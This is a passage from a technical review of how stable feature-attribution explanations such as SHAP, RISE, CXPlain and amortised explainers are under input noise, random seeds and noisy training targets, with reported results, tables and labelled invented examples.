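Lin and colleagues extend the analysis to other ways of removing features. If the model is $L$-Lipschitz everywhere, its output on a partial input is also $L$-Lipschitz when fixed values, or values drawn from the data regardless of the other features, replace the missing ones. If the replacements depend on the remaining features, the constant rises to

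$$L+2BM,$$

where $B$ is the largest absolute output and $M$ describes how quickly the distribution of the missing features changes with the known ones. $M$ is zero for independent features but can be large when one column almost duplicates a combination of others. With $L=2$, $B=1$ and $M=5$, the constant is 12 instead of 2, so the removal rule alone can allow explanations to change six times as much.

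Lin and colleagues also separate the removal rule from how a method summarises the outputs. They write the summary as a matrix that multiplies the model's outputs on all subsets of features. A matrix of zeros would give perfect robustness, for the same reason the constant explainer is perfectly stable.

### What Khan and colleagues measured

Their experiments used three simulated tables, two real ones (measurements of rice grains and telescope signals) and two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained a four-layer network with a strong limit, a weak limit or no limit on its Lipschitz constant. With the strong limit, the astuteness of SHAP, RISE and CXPlain all reached 1 at smaller values of $\lambda$ than without it. But the smoother models could be less accurate. On MNIST, test accuracy was 97.6% with no limit, 96.9% with the weak limit and 80.9% with the strong one. On CIFAR-10,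 it was 49.7%, 49.1% and 32.8%, respectively.

They then compared the explainers on four types of classifier. The table gives the results for an ordinary four-layer network. Each figure is astuteness averaged over a range of $\lambda$ values, and the last column is the theoretical minimum, given the model's measured smoothness.

| Dataset | SHAP | CXPlain | RISE | Predicted minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
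| Orange Skin (simulated) | 0.969 | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.480 |
| Nonlinear Additive (simulated) | 0.981 | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.696 |
| Switch (simulated) | 0.996 | 0.948 | 0.988 | 0.909 |
| Rice | 0.932 | 0.932 | 0.824 | 0.793 |
| Telescope | 0.955 | 0.944 | 0.863 | 0.610 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.866 | 0.642 |
| MNIST | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.826 | 0.469 |

Khan and colleagues conclude that CXPlain is the most robust of the three and RISE the least. Their detailed results support the ranking of RISE, which had the lowest score in 24 of 27 combinations of dataset and classifier. But SHAP scored higher than CXPlain in 18 combinations and lower in seven, with two ties. SHAP was ahead in 15 of the 20 combinations that used tables, while CXPlain was ahead in four of the seven that used images, by at most 0.006.

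RISE also had the lowest measured stability, although its theoretical limit on instability is half that of the other two. The limits are worst cases, and methods can stay below them by very different amounts, so a lower limit does not make a method more stable in practice.

The experiment provides little evidence about input noise. Khan and colleagues set the radius $r$ to the median distance between data points, so about half of all pairs counted as nearby. Many of these pairs in MNIST must show different digits, and an explanation of why one image is a 3 should differ from an explanation of why another is a 7.

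Changing the explained model can reverse the ranking of two methods, as Khan and colleagues found when they compared SHAP with LIME on four benchmark tables. LIME had higher astuteness on all four when the model was a neural network, but SHAP had higher astuteness on three when it was logistic regression. On a table of home-equity loans, for example, LIME scored 0.506 and SHAP 0.130 with the network, while LIME scored 0.045 and SHAP 0.177 with logistic regression. Both methods are per-instance, so amortisation does not explain the reversal.

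### Could the scale of the scores explain the ranking?

CXPlain's scores add up to 1, SHAP's add up to a difference between predictions, and RISE's are average predictions. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that such differences in range make it hard to compare the sensitivity of methods.

In an invented example that shows how large the effect can be, a loan model uses ten features and gives a refusal probability of 0.10 when all are missing. Each feature adds 0.08 for one applicant, bringing the probability to 0.90, and 0.02 for another, bringing it to 0.30. The table gives the score every feature receives and the Euclidean distance between the two explanations.

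| Method | Applicant at 0.90 | Applicant at 0.30 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXPlain's exact shares | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Shapley value | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| RISE, keeping each feature half the time | 0.54 | 0.21 | 1.04 |

CXPlain looks the most stable and RISE the least, as Khan and colleagues concluded, although all three methods describe the same simple model correctly. RISE does badly because each of its ten scores includes the overall level of the prediction. The example also shows why the methods can't be ranked by their theoretical limits. The two predictions differ by 0.60, which allows distances of up to 1.90 for RISE and 3.79 for Shapley values, but the Shapley values stay far below their limit because the two bracketed terms in the proof nearly cancel.

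Scores that add up to 1 have an even greater advantage on images. If they are non-negative, two sets of these scores can never be more than $\sqrt2$ apart. Two images that differ by 0.5 in each of 400 pixels are 10 apart, so the change in the scores is at most about 0.14 times the change in the image. Even random scores of this kind would pass the test for every $\lambda$ above that ratio.

Khan and colleagues do not describe rescaling the scores before comparing them. Schwab and Karlen, in their own accuracy tests, divided each method's absolute scores by their sum. Doing the same in a stability test would make it fairer but would also hide some real changes. When "good" becomes "goood", the increase in loss from removing "not" falls from 2.20 to 0.56, while its share of the total falls only from 0.84 to 0.78.

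Normalising can also amplify noise. If a model compares three 8s with a single 1, it can lose any one digit and still give the same answer, so all the increases in loss may be tiny. If two of the digits have increases of 0.002 and 0.001 and the others have none, their shares are 0.67 and 0.33, and a change of 0.001 in each increase can swap them. This may be one reason why CXPlain trailed SHAP on most of the tables despite the favourable scale, but the experiments do not test it.

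### Can an amortised explanation be steadier than the exact one?

Khan and colleagues' theorem covers the exact difference between two model outputs. CXPlain's targets are normalised differences in loss, and its network only approximates them. A guarantee for any amortised explainer has to account for its network's errors.

Let $a(x)$ be the exact explanation of $x$, $g(x)$ the amortised one, and $e(x)=\|g(x)-a(x)\|$ the size of the error. The change in the amortised explanation is

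$$g(x)-g(x')=\big[a(x)-a(x')\big]+\big[g(x)-a(x)\big]-\big[g(x')-a(x')\big],$$

and the triangle inequality gives

$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|\le\|a(x)-a(x')\|+e(x)+e(x').$$

For example, if the exact explanation changes by 0.03 and the network's error has size 0.05 at both inputs, the amortised explanation changes by at most 0.13. If the two errors also have the same direction, they cancel and the change is exactly 0.03.

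A smooth model makes the first term small when the inputs are close together, but the errors can still be large. The amortised explanation could therefore be unstable even for a very smooth model. How quickly it changes also depends on the explainer's weights, which the theorem doesn't constrain.

The inequality can be turned round:

$$e(x)+e(x')\ge\|a(x)-a(x')\|-\|g(x)-g(x')\|.$$

If an amortised explanation changes less between two inputs than the exact explanation does, as with the misspelt review, it must be wrong for at least one of them.

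| | Exact, "not" | Exact, other word | Amortised, "not" | Amortised, other word | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.40 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| "not goood" | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.36 | −0.03 | 0.16 |

The misspelling moves the exact explanation by 0.255 and the invented amortised one by 0.041. The amortised explainer's errors before and after the misspelling must therefore add up to at least the difference, 0.214, and here their sum is almost exactly that. The amortised explainer is about six times as steady because it misses most of a real change. It still gives "not" a score of 0.36 after the misspelling has cut the word's exact contribution to 0.20.

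A faithful explanation can therefore be sensitive. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) reports that Greedy-AS, a method designed to follow the model's decision boundary closely, had relatively high sensitivity on handwritten digits. The paper suggests that the model's own sensitivity may be the cause.

Exact explanations often take too much computation, so the practical alternative to an amortised explainer is a per-instance estimate, which has errors too. Those errors come from fresh random draws, so they usually don't cancel when the explanations of two inputs are compared. In the example with an exact change of 0.03, independent random errors with a typical size of 0.05 would make the estimate change by about 0.08. An amortised explainer with the same error of 0.05 at both inputs would change by only 0.03, so it can be steadier than a per-instance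 estimate without being less accurate.

CXPlain would allow a clean test of the two cases, because computing the exact importance shares takes only one model run per feature and one for the full input. Researchers could add noise to an input with a known label, recompute the shares, and check whether the explainer network's output changed more or less than the exact shares. Khan and colleagues compared CXPlain with SHAP and RISE, which define importance differently, so their results can't separate the effect of the explainer network from that of the definition.

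An explanation can deviate from an exact score without becoming less faithful, since the exact score may be a poor summary of the model. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) tested SmoothGrad on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Modest smoothing lowered both sensitivity and infidelity for every explanation method the study smoothed. Suppose the gradient swings between 5 and −3 within a small region, while the output rises overall at a rate of 1. An average gradient of 1 predicts the effect of a large step better than either exact value. However, SmoothGrad smooths deliberately and over an adjustable radius, whereas an amortised explainer smooths wherever its training leaves it unable to distinguish inputs.

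### Making the explained model smoother

The theorems suggest improving the model before working on the explainer. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) studied this for gradients and related per-instance methods. They added Gaussian noise to 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.5% to 2.5% of the pixel-value range. The classifier's accuracy fell only mildly, but the correlation between the original and noisy explanations fell sharply.

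Gradients depend on a different kind of smoothness from removal-based scores. If $h(x)$ is the gradient of the model's output, then

$$\|h(x)-h(x')\|\le H^{*}\,\|x-x'\|,$$

where $H^{*}$ is the largest size of the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. The model $f(x)=3x$ has no curvature, so its gradient is 3 everywhere. But the effect of replacing $x$ with zero is $3x$, which doubles when $x$ goes from 1 to 2. A steep but straight model can therefore have perfectly stable gradients and much less stable removal-based scores.

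Dombrowski and colleagues reduced curvature by penalising large weights during training, replacing the sharp corner of the ReLU activation with a smooth curve, and penalising the second derivatives. Each change made explanations more similar under noise, and combining them worked best.

These changes need extra settings or computation, but ordinary training can have a similar effect. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) trained image classifiers by stochastic gradient descent with a high learning rate, close to the point where training breaks down. Large steps overshoot narrow valleys in the loss, so training can settle only where the loss curves gently as the weights change. In the simplified setting they analyse, the limit on this curvature is proportional to $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. They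 prove that, under further assumptions, lower curvature with respect to the weights also tends to mean lower curvature with respect to the input.

The table shows their results for ResNet-50, an image classifier, on a dataset with ten classes. They searched for the small change to each image that altered its gradient explanation most, after scaling every explanation to length 1. A change of 0 in the explanation means it kept its direction, and 2 means it reversed.

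| Training | Accuracy | Worst-case change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning rate | 77% | 0.61 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Explicit penalty on input gradients | 84% | 0.11 |
| Smoother activations swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 |

A change of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees between the two explanations, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The explicit penalty gave nearly the same stability as the high learning rate but made training take about four times as long. In the last row, the explanations are again stable but not useful, because they stopped changing only after the classifier had fallen to chance accuracy.

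The improvement was smaller under random noise. The average change fell from 0.23 to 0.15 for ResNet-50, and from 0.05 to 0.01 for a vision transformer. But for ResNet-50, the change in Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from one of the classifier's inner layers, rose from 0.01 to 0.05. Mehrpanah and colleagues also found that explanations taken from a transformer's attention weights often did not benefit. Those weights must add up to 1, and a high learning rate concentrates them on fewer parts of the image, so they can change more.

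The explained model thus strongly affects stability, but the explanation method matters too. With the standard learning rate, the worst-case change for ResNet-50 ranged from 0.03 for guided backpropagation, a modified gradient, to 0.61 for the plain gradient.

All the explainers in these two studies were per-instance methods. With an amortised explainer, a smoother model makes the exact explanation change less but doesn't necessarily reduce the explainer's own errors. Khan and colleagues' experiment with constrained networks is the best evidence that amortised explainers still benefit, since CXPlain's explanations became more stable along with the others. A smoother model may also be easier for an explainer to approximate, which would reduce its errors.

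### Few direct tests on images and time series

Few tests add noise to an image or time series and compare a separately trained explainer with a per-instance method. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's test of their self-explaining network on images comes close, although its explainer is part of the model. Without the penalty on the network's coefficients, slight noise changed the learned explanations considerably, and stronger penalties made them steadier. Training one network on many images was therefore not enough to make its explanations stable.

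For time series, *CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) combines learned and per-instance steps. Networks trained on many sequences learn a set of short patterns and how much each one matters in different contexts, such as a rising trend. For a new sequence, CoLaX marks the stretches where a pattern's weighted match exceeds a threshold. It then queries the explained classifier with different combinations of these stretches to compute each stretch's Shapley value. On simulated sequences, where the stretches that matter are known, CoLaX's scores picked them out better than the strongest rival method's did, with an area under the precision–recall curve that was 30% higher on average.

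This result is about accuracy, not stability under input noise. The learned part could make explanations steadier by dividing similar sequences in similar ways. It could also make them jump, because a tiny change can remove a stretch whose match is just above the threshold, which changes how credit is divided among the rest.

*A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to sequences from an epilepsy dataset and measures how much the segments' scores change. As with Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's network, the explanation is part of the model, so the test doesn't compare two ways of explaining the same classifier.

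Several other tests of "robustness" put the noise somewhere else:

- *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) adds noise to the explainer's training inputs and retrains it. On a table of mushrooms, the explanations hardly changed, which is evidence of stability under training randomness.
- *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) adds noise to finished counterfactual explanations, which are altered sequences that change the prediction. With noise in half of the time steps, more than 80% still had the intended effect. The test does not show whether a noisy input would have produced the same counterfactual.
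- *FastSHAP* (2021) trains its image explainer on smaller and smaller portions of the data and measures how well the scores still identify important pixels. This tests how much data the explainer needs.

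## Why do repeated runs of a per-instance method disagree, and does amortisation cure it?

Estimated Shapley values vary between runs because each run draws its own random masks or orderings. Yang and colleagues measured this sampling noise on text classifiers and trained an amortised explainer to avoid it. Their explainer gives the same explanation each time it runs on the same input, but retraining it with a different seed changes the explanations about as much as rerunning the slow method it learned from does.

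### Two runs on the same review

The study uses two classifiers built on BERT, a language model that turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. One classifier labels Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The other takes sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset and decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Yang and colleagues explained 500 inputs from each dataset five times, each time with a different random seed, and compared the runs in pairs.

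| Method | Rank correlation, Yelp | Top-five tokens shared, Yelp | Squared error, Yelp | Seconds per input, Yelp | Rank correlation, MNLI | Seconds per input, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 masks | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 masks | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 masks | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.03 | 33 | 0.52 | 20 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 masks | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.01 | 123 | 0.76 | 89 |
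| Permutation sampling, 25 orderings | 0.84 | 3.41 | 0.01 | 184 | 0.75 | 128 |

With 200 masks, two KernelSHAP explanations of the same Yelp review shared only about one of their top five tokens. With 2,000 masks, their rank correlation was still just below 0.40, the threshold Yang and colleagues use for moderate agreement.

Permutation sampling had the highest rank correlation on Yelp, but its 25 orderings took 50% longer than 8,000 KernelSHAP masks. On MNLI, the two methods had almost the same correlation. KernelSHAP with 8,000 masks was slightly more consistent about the top five tokens on both datasets, so its extra disagreement on Yelp must be among lower-ranked tokens. This is probably because permutation sampling gives a score of exactly 0 to any token that never changes the output, while KernelSHAP's regression can shift some sampling error from influential tokens onto irrelevant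 ones.

### Why longer texts are worse

Rank correlation had already fallen considerably at 20 tokens and generally kept falling as texts got longer. Yang and colleagues attribute this to short phrases that strongly affect the label, such as "not good". A longer text contains more phrases, so a sample of the same size is more likely to miss some of them.

KernelSHAP's weighting suggests a somewhat different account. To rank two tokens against each other, the regression needs masks that keep one and drop the other. In a text of $d$ tokens, the probability that a sampled mask separates a given pair is

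$$\frac{1}{1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{d-1}},$$

which is about 0.35 for ten tokens and 0.19 for 100. Out of 200 masks, about 71 separate the pair in the short text and only 39 do so in the long one. The probability that a mask keeps both tokens actually rises with length, from 0.32 to 0.40, so the phrase itself doesn't become rarer in the sample. Masks that isolate the effect of one of its words do.

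The masks that do separate the pair are also harder to interpret in a long text, because the presence or absence of the other 98 tokens changes the output and adds noise to the comparison. More tokens also share the same total, so their scores tend to be closer together and a smaller error can swap their order.

### Why low squared error did not mean stable rankings

KernelSHAP with 25 masks had the lowest squared error on Yelp and also the lowest rank correlation. As with applicant A's loan scores, this can happen when scores are close enough that small changes reorder them. Squared error and rank correlation were correlated at −0.41 across the five Yelp settings, which is far from significant with five points.

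The error of 0.82 for 200 masks, by contrast, is strangely large. It corresponds to a typical difference of 0.9 per token, although the probability being explained can't change by more than 1 in total. A possible cause is that regression becomes erratic when it has about as many unknowns as observations, as it would with 200 masks and a review of roughly 200 tokens. The study doesn't test this.

Hwang and colleagues found the same mismatch in tabular data. They measured how much pairs of KernelSHAP runs disagreed and compared this with reference levels from randomised models. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the Euclidean distance between runs almost never exceeded its reference level. But for one neural network, the top three features differed by more than the reference level in 49% of comparisons, and the most important feature changed in 43%. The dataset has only ten features, so rankings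 can be unstable even when inputs are short.

### Learning from the slow method

Yang and colleagues' amortised explainer is a second BERT network with a linear layer on top. If $e_i$ is the network's embedding of token $i$, the token's score is

$$g(x)_i=w^{\top}e_i+b,$$

with the same $w$ and $b$ for every token of every text. The reference explanations it imitates come from permutation sampling with 25 orderings. Besides the 25,000 for Yelp, Yang and colleagues took 9,815 for MNLI from a public collection, and they used 80% of each set for training.

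Computing 25,000 references at 184 seconds each takes almost 1,300 hours on one graphics processor. KernelSHAP with 2,000 masks could explain about 138,000 reviews in that time. However, the explainer already performed well with about 5,000 Yelp examples, and computing references for that many would take a fifth of the time.

Once trained, the network explains a text in under 50 milliseconds. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's scores and the reference explanations.

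| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 masks | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 masks | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 masks | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| FastSHAP | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Amortised explainer | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Second run of the reference method | 0.84 | 0.75 |

On Yelp, the amortised explainer came closer to the reference than KernelSHAP with 2,000 masks, although KernelSHAP took more than 600 times as long. On MNLI, where the explainer had fewer than half as many training examples, it was much further from the reference than KernelSHAP.

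FastSHAP's low scores are weak evidence against training on the objective. Because of memory limits, Yang and colleagues trained it on one text at a time with 32 masks per text, and the optimisation was unstable even after an extensive search for good settings. They blame the unreliable targets that so few masks provide, but an explainer can still learn from noisy targets, because a network can average out noise across many inputs.

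The squared errors for the amortised explainer are hard to interpret. On Yelp its error was 0.0000045, while the squared difference between two runs of the reference method was 0.0066. If the runs' errors are independent, noise in a single reference explanation accounts for half of that difference, 0.0033, and no explainer can have a lower error on new texts. The two figures are therefore probably on different scales. Yang and colleagues recommend rank correlation as the main measure.

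They also tested faithfulness by masking the highest-scoring 1% to 20% of tokens and measuring how far the classifier's accuracy fell. Accuracy fell further when the masked tokens were chosen by the amortised explainer than by KernelSHAP with 200 masks, but less far than by KernelSHAP with 2,000. On Yelp this reverses the order in the table. Rank correlation counts every token equally, while the masking test depends only on the highest-scoring tokens, where KernelSHAP is relatively reliable.

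Another test used explanations to help adapt the MNLI classifier to a dataset of paraphrases. Accuracy was 68.0% with the amortised explanations, 67.4% with KernelSHAP's, and 67.3% when every token had the same score, so this test hardly distinguishes good explanations from uninformative ones.

### The randomness moves to the training run

Explainers that Yang and colleagues trained with different seeds had an average rank correlation of 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI. For two runs of the reference method, the correlation was 0.84 on Yelp and 0.75 on MNLI. On Yelp, retraining therefore changed the ranking somewhat more than rerunning the reference method did, and on MNLI it changed the ranking about as much.

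Less training data made the explainers much less consistent. When each one trained on its own random tenth of the data, the correlation was 0.40 on Yelp and 0.45 on MNLI. These figures barely reach Yang and colleagues' own threshold for moderate agreement, although they call the result stable. With 70% of the data, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.65. They rose further at 100%, perhaps partly because explainers trained on the full dataset share the same examples and differ only in their seeds.

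Amortisation thus replaces many separate random draws with one draw that affects every explanation. This is useful in practice because a customer who asks twice for an explanation of the same decision receives the same one. But it hides the uncertainty from anyone who doesn't retrain the explainer. An ensemble like Schwab and Karlen's would reveal it, and every explainer in the ensemble could use the same compute-intensive reference explanations.

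Agreement between seeds also overstates accuracy. Suppose each explainer's scores were the true scores plus errors that are unrelated from one seed to the next. An agreement of 0.76 between explainers would then imply a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.76}\approx0.87$ with the true scores. By the same reasoning, a reference explanation on Yelp has a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.84}\approx0.92$ with the truth. The correlation between explainer and reference should then be

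$$0.87\times0.92\approx0.80,$$

but the measured value is 0.61. On MNLI the same calculation predicts 0.76, and the measured value is 0.42. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and only approximate for ranks.) Much of the error must therefore be common to all the seeds, and averaging several explainers would not remove it.

### Refining the output with a few orderings

Yang and colleagues use the name "local adaption" for their combination of the two approaches. It adds the changes in the classifier's output along $m$ random orderings to the network's scores:

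$$\phi^{(m)}=\frac1m\Big(g(x)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Delta_j\Big).$$

$\Delta_j$ contains the changes for ordering $j$, so the network's output gets the same weight as one ordering. Dividing by $m$ instead of $m+1$ makes the scores too large but doesn't affect their ranking. With two orderings, the scores are too large by half. The table gives the rank correlation with the reference explanations.

| Orderings | Yelp, orderings alone | Yelp, with the network | MNLI, orderings alone | MNLI, with the network |
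|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.61 | – | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The network alone was about as accurate as three orderings on Yelp and two on MNLI. Its contribution shrank quickly as the number of orderings grew, and with five it added only 0.02 on either dataset. Yang and colleagues expect the orderings to help most with important tokens the network missed, such as rare words.

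The result has less sampling noise than the same orderings would produce alone. If a token's score from one ordering has variance $\sigma^2$, averaging $m$ orderings alone gives a variance of $\sigma^2/m$, while dividing the sum by $m+1$ gives $m\sigma^2/(m+1)^2$. For two orderings, these are $0.50\sigma^2$ and $0.22\sigma^2$. However, one third of the network's own error then stays in the result. The weights are also fixed, so a poor explainer gets the same weight as a good one.

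### A change of dataset is not input noise

Yang and colleagues also applied the explainer trained on Yelp to SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. Its outputs correlated with the reference explanations at about 0.50 and took 0.017 seconds per sentence. KernelSHAP reached 0.46 in 1.6 seconds with 100 masks and did slightly better with 200. The explainer had evidently learned something about sentiment that carries over from restaurants to films. Yang and colleagues still advise against using it on a new kind of text without checking it first.

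This experiment changes the source of the texts, and the others change only the seed. None of the experiments makes a small change to a text and compares the explanations before and after, so the study provides no evidence about stability under input noise. Under the explainer's formula, a misspelling that changes a token's embedding from $e_i$ to $e_i'$ changes its score by $w^{\top}(e_i'-e_i)$. BERT computes each embedding from the whole text, so one misspelt word can change the scores of all the others.

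### Newer language models

The seed comparison took more than 2,000 hours on one graphics processor, which may help explain why close replications on larger models are hard to find. Yang's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment*, reprints the study with the same figures and still covers only BERT. Most of the recent measurements concern other sources of variation.

One source of disagreement is randomness in the training of the explained model. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model for each task, changing only the seed. They kept those with equivalent accuracy and explained them with a deterministic method. When one class of sentences contained the name "John" and the other "James", the explanations agreed almost perfectly across copies. When only the absence of "John"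 marked the second class, the average correlation between explanations for that class fell to around 0.7. The method can score only words that are present, so it had no decisive word to highlight in those sentences.

High average agreement can also hide reversals in the order of individual tokens. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.956 between attention-based explanations of models fine-tuned on SST-2 with five seeds, yet 14.5% of the neighbouring token pairs had an unstable order. An amortised explainer doesn't remove this variation, because retraining the classifier usually means retraining the explainer too, and the new explanations will then reflect both changes.

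Generative models add a source of noise that the BERT classifiers lacked. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that Shapley values assume a deterministic model, whereas a language model's output is usually partly random. *Shapley in Context* (2026) raises the same concern about models used through an online service, and measures how far each feature's rank in a single explanation is from its rank in the average explanation. Even exact Shapley calculations would vary between runs. If each of the four outputs in the "not good" example had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the score of "not" would have noise with the same standard deviation.

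*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Seq2SHAP, the closest recent counterpart to Yang and colleagues' explainer, built for models that answer questions about images. Seq2SHAP takes the explained model's internal states as input and is trained on KernelSHAP explanations with 512 masks each. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it took 0.13 seconds per question, while KernelSHAP with 1,500 masks took 23.37 seconds.

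Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues compared the two methods on a single number per question, which measures how much the answer relies on the text instead of the image. The correlation was 0.99 on both test sets. But KernelSHAP with only 200 masks did equally well, because the number averages the scores of many tokens and image regions, and their errors partly cancel. The result is therefore not comparable with the token rankings on Yelp. In a separate comparison of design choices, they trained each explainer with two seeds but reported only the averages, so the agreement between trained explainers is unknown. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains an explainer for the internal features of another language model, reports steady average scores across four seeds, but such averages can stay the same while the explanations of individual features change.

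A smaller test of Seq2SHAP does examine individual scores. Two parts of an input that have the same effect in every combination should have equal Shapley values. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues found 38 pairs that nearly met this condition in 32 questions that were not in the training data. Within these pairs, KernelSHAP's scores differed by an average of 0.41 standard deviations and Seq2SHAP's by 0.19, which suggests that the network had averaged out some of the sampling noise in its training data. The constant explainer would also pass this test, but Seq2SHAP's scores for parts with almost no effect were about as close to zero as KernelSHAP's, though there were only five such parts.

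An amortised explainer can be small. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a method that scores earlier parts of a text by how much attention the language model gives them while generating its answer. The method learns one coefficient for each of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, by removing random parts of many training texts and predicting the effect. The same coefficients then apply to every new text. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads needs 1,024 coefficients, compared with roughly 110 million parameters in Yang and colleagues' BERT explainer, so changing the seed may alter the explanations less.

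## How can a network trained on noisy explanations be more accurate than they are?

Accurate training targets take a lot of computation, so Covert and colleagues train amortised explainers on rough estimates, a method they call stochastic amortisation. The trained network can be far more accurate than its targets because the targets' random errors differ from one input to the next and largely cancel. If the targets are consistently wrong in the same direction, the network learns that error too.

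### What noise does to the training loss

Let $a(x)$ be the exact explanation of $x$, and let $\tilde a(x)$ be a random estimate of it, such as Shapley values from a few orderings. The network $g_\theta$ minimises

$$\tilde L(\theta)=\mathbb E\,\big\|g_\theta(x)-\tilde a(x)\big\|^2,$$

where the average runs over inputs and over the estimator's random draws. If $\bar a(x)$ is the average of all possible estimates for $x$, the bias and variance of the targets are

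$$B=\mathbb E\,\big\|\bar a(x)-a(x)\big\|^2,\qquad N=\mathbb E\,\big\|\tilde a(x)-\bar a(x)\big\|^2.$$

The difference between the network's output and a target splits into two parts, $g_\theta(x)-\bar a(x)$ and $\bar a(x)-\tilde a(x)$. For any given input, the second part averages zero, so the cross term disappears when the sum is squared:

$$\tilde L(\theta)=\mathbb E\,\big\|g_\theta(x)-\bar a(x)\big\|^2+N.$$

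If the estimates are unbiased, $\bar a(x)$ equals $a(x)$, and the first term is the loss $L_{\text{reg}}$ on exact targets. Then

$$\tilde L(\theta)=L_{\text{reg}}(\theta)+N.$$

Since $N$ does not depend on the network, the same parameters minimise both losses.

For biased estimates, Covert and colleagues prove a two-sided bound. In terms of square roots, it is

$$\Big|\sqrt{\tilde L(\theta)-N}-\sqrt{B}\Big|\ \le\ \sqrt{L_{\text{reg}}(\theta)}\ \le\ \sqrt{\tilde L(\theta)-N}+\sqrt{B}.$$

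Suppose the network is typically 0.02 away from the average target, and the average target is typically 0.10 away from the truth. The network's typical error is then between 0.08 and 0.12. More training can reduce the 0.02 to zero, which leaves a typical error of 0.10.

Variance slows learning instead. For a linear explainer trained by stochastic gradient descent on unbiased targets, Covert and colleagues show that after $T$ steps the expected loss on exact targets is at most

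$$\frac{C\,(N_q+K)}{T+1}.$$

Here $N_q$ is the noise variance, with large inputs weighted more heavily, while $C$ and $K$ depend on the inputs and on a limit to the size of the parameters. Noisier targets therefore require more steps, but the bound still falls to zero. Covert and colleagues expect the same pattern for neural networks, although very high noise could prevent training from working.

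A large network can also memorise a small training set, including the errors in its targets, which brings its training loss below $N$. To detect this, Covert and colleagues test the network on separate images with their own noisy estimates and keep the version that does best.

### Pooling similar reviews

Suppose a dataset contains many copies of the review "not good" with small differences that do not affect the classifier. The exact Shapley value of "not" is 0.45 in all of them. A target from a single random ordering is either 0.10 or 0.80, so it is always wrong by 0.35. If the explainer gives "not" the same score $s$ in all these reviews, the expected loss for that word is

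$$(s-0.45)^2+0.1225,$$

which is lowest at 0.45, a value that none of the targets has.

With $n$ reviews, the best shared score is the average of the $n$ targets, and its typical error is $0.35/\sqrt n$, or 0.07 for 25 reviews and 0.035 for 100. A per-instance method would need 100 orderings for one review to match the accuracy the explainer gets from one ordering for each of 100 reviews.

If one of the reviews is instead "not goood", the exact score of "not" in that review is 0.20. A single ordering gives 0.10 or 0.30, so this review's own target is wrong by only 0.10. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) if the explainer still gives every review the same score.

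| Reviews pooled, including one misspelt | Error for an ordinary review | Error for the misspelt review |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0.350 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.166 | 0.242 |
| 25 | 0.069 | 0.250 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 0.250 |

With 25 reviews, the shared score averages 0.44, which is nearly right for the 24 ordinary reviews but 0.24 too high for the misspelt one. Adding more ordinary reviews reduces the random error but moves the average further from the misspelt review's correct score of 0.20. This bias adds only 0.0024 to the mean squared error across the 25 reviews, so an accuracy figure for the whole dataset would hardly show it.

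All the targets in this example are unbiased, so $B$ is zero. The explainer is still biased because it gives the same score to inputs that should get different ones. A more flexible network could remove this bias if it had enough misspelt reviews to learn from.

### Noisy targets for photographs

Covert and colleagues tested the method on ImageNette, a ten-class photograph dataset with 9,469 training images. They divided each image into 196 patches and removed a patch by setting it to zero. They explained a vision transformer that they had fine-tuned on partly masked images. They initialised the explainer with this classifier's weights and added a few layers to output a score for each patch and class.

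The targets came from KernelSHAP with as few as 512 masks per image. The reference explanations used one million masks each, which took so much computation that they were computed for only 100 images. The explainer's squared error matched that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 masks, depending on the quality of the targets. With 512-mask targets, it matched KernelSHAP with about 20,000 masks, 40 times as many as the targets used.

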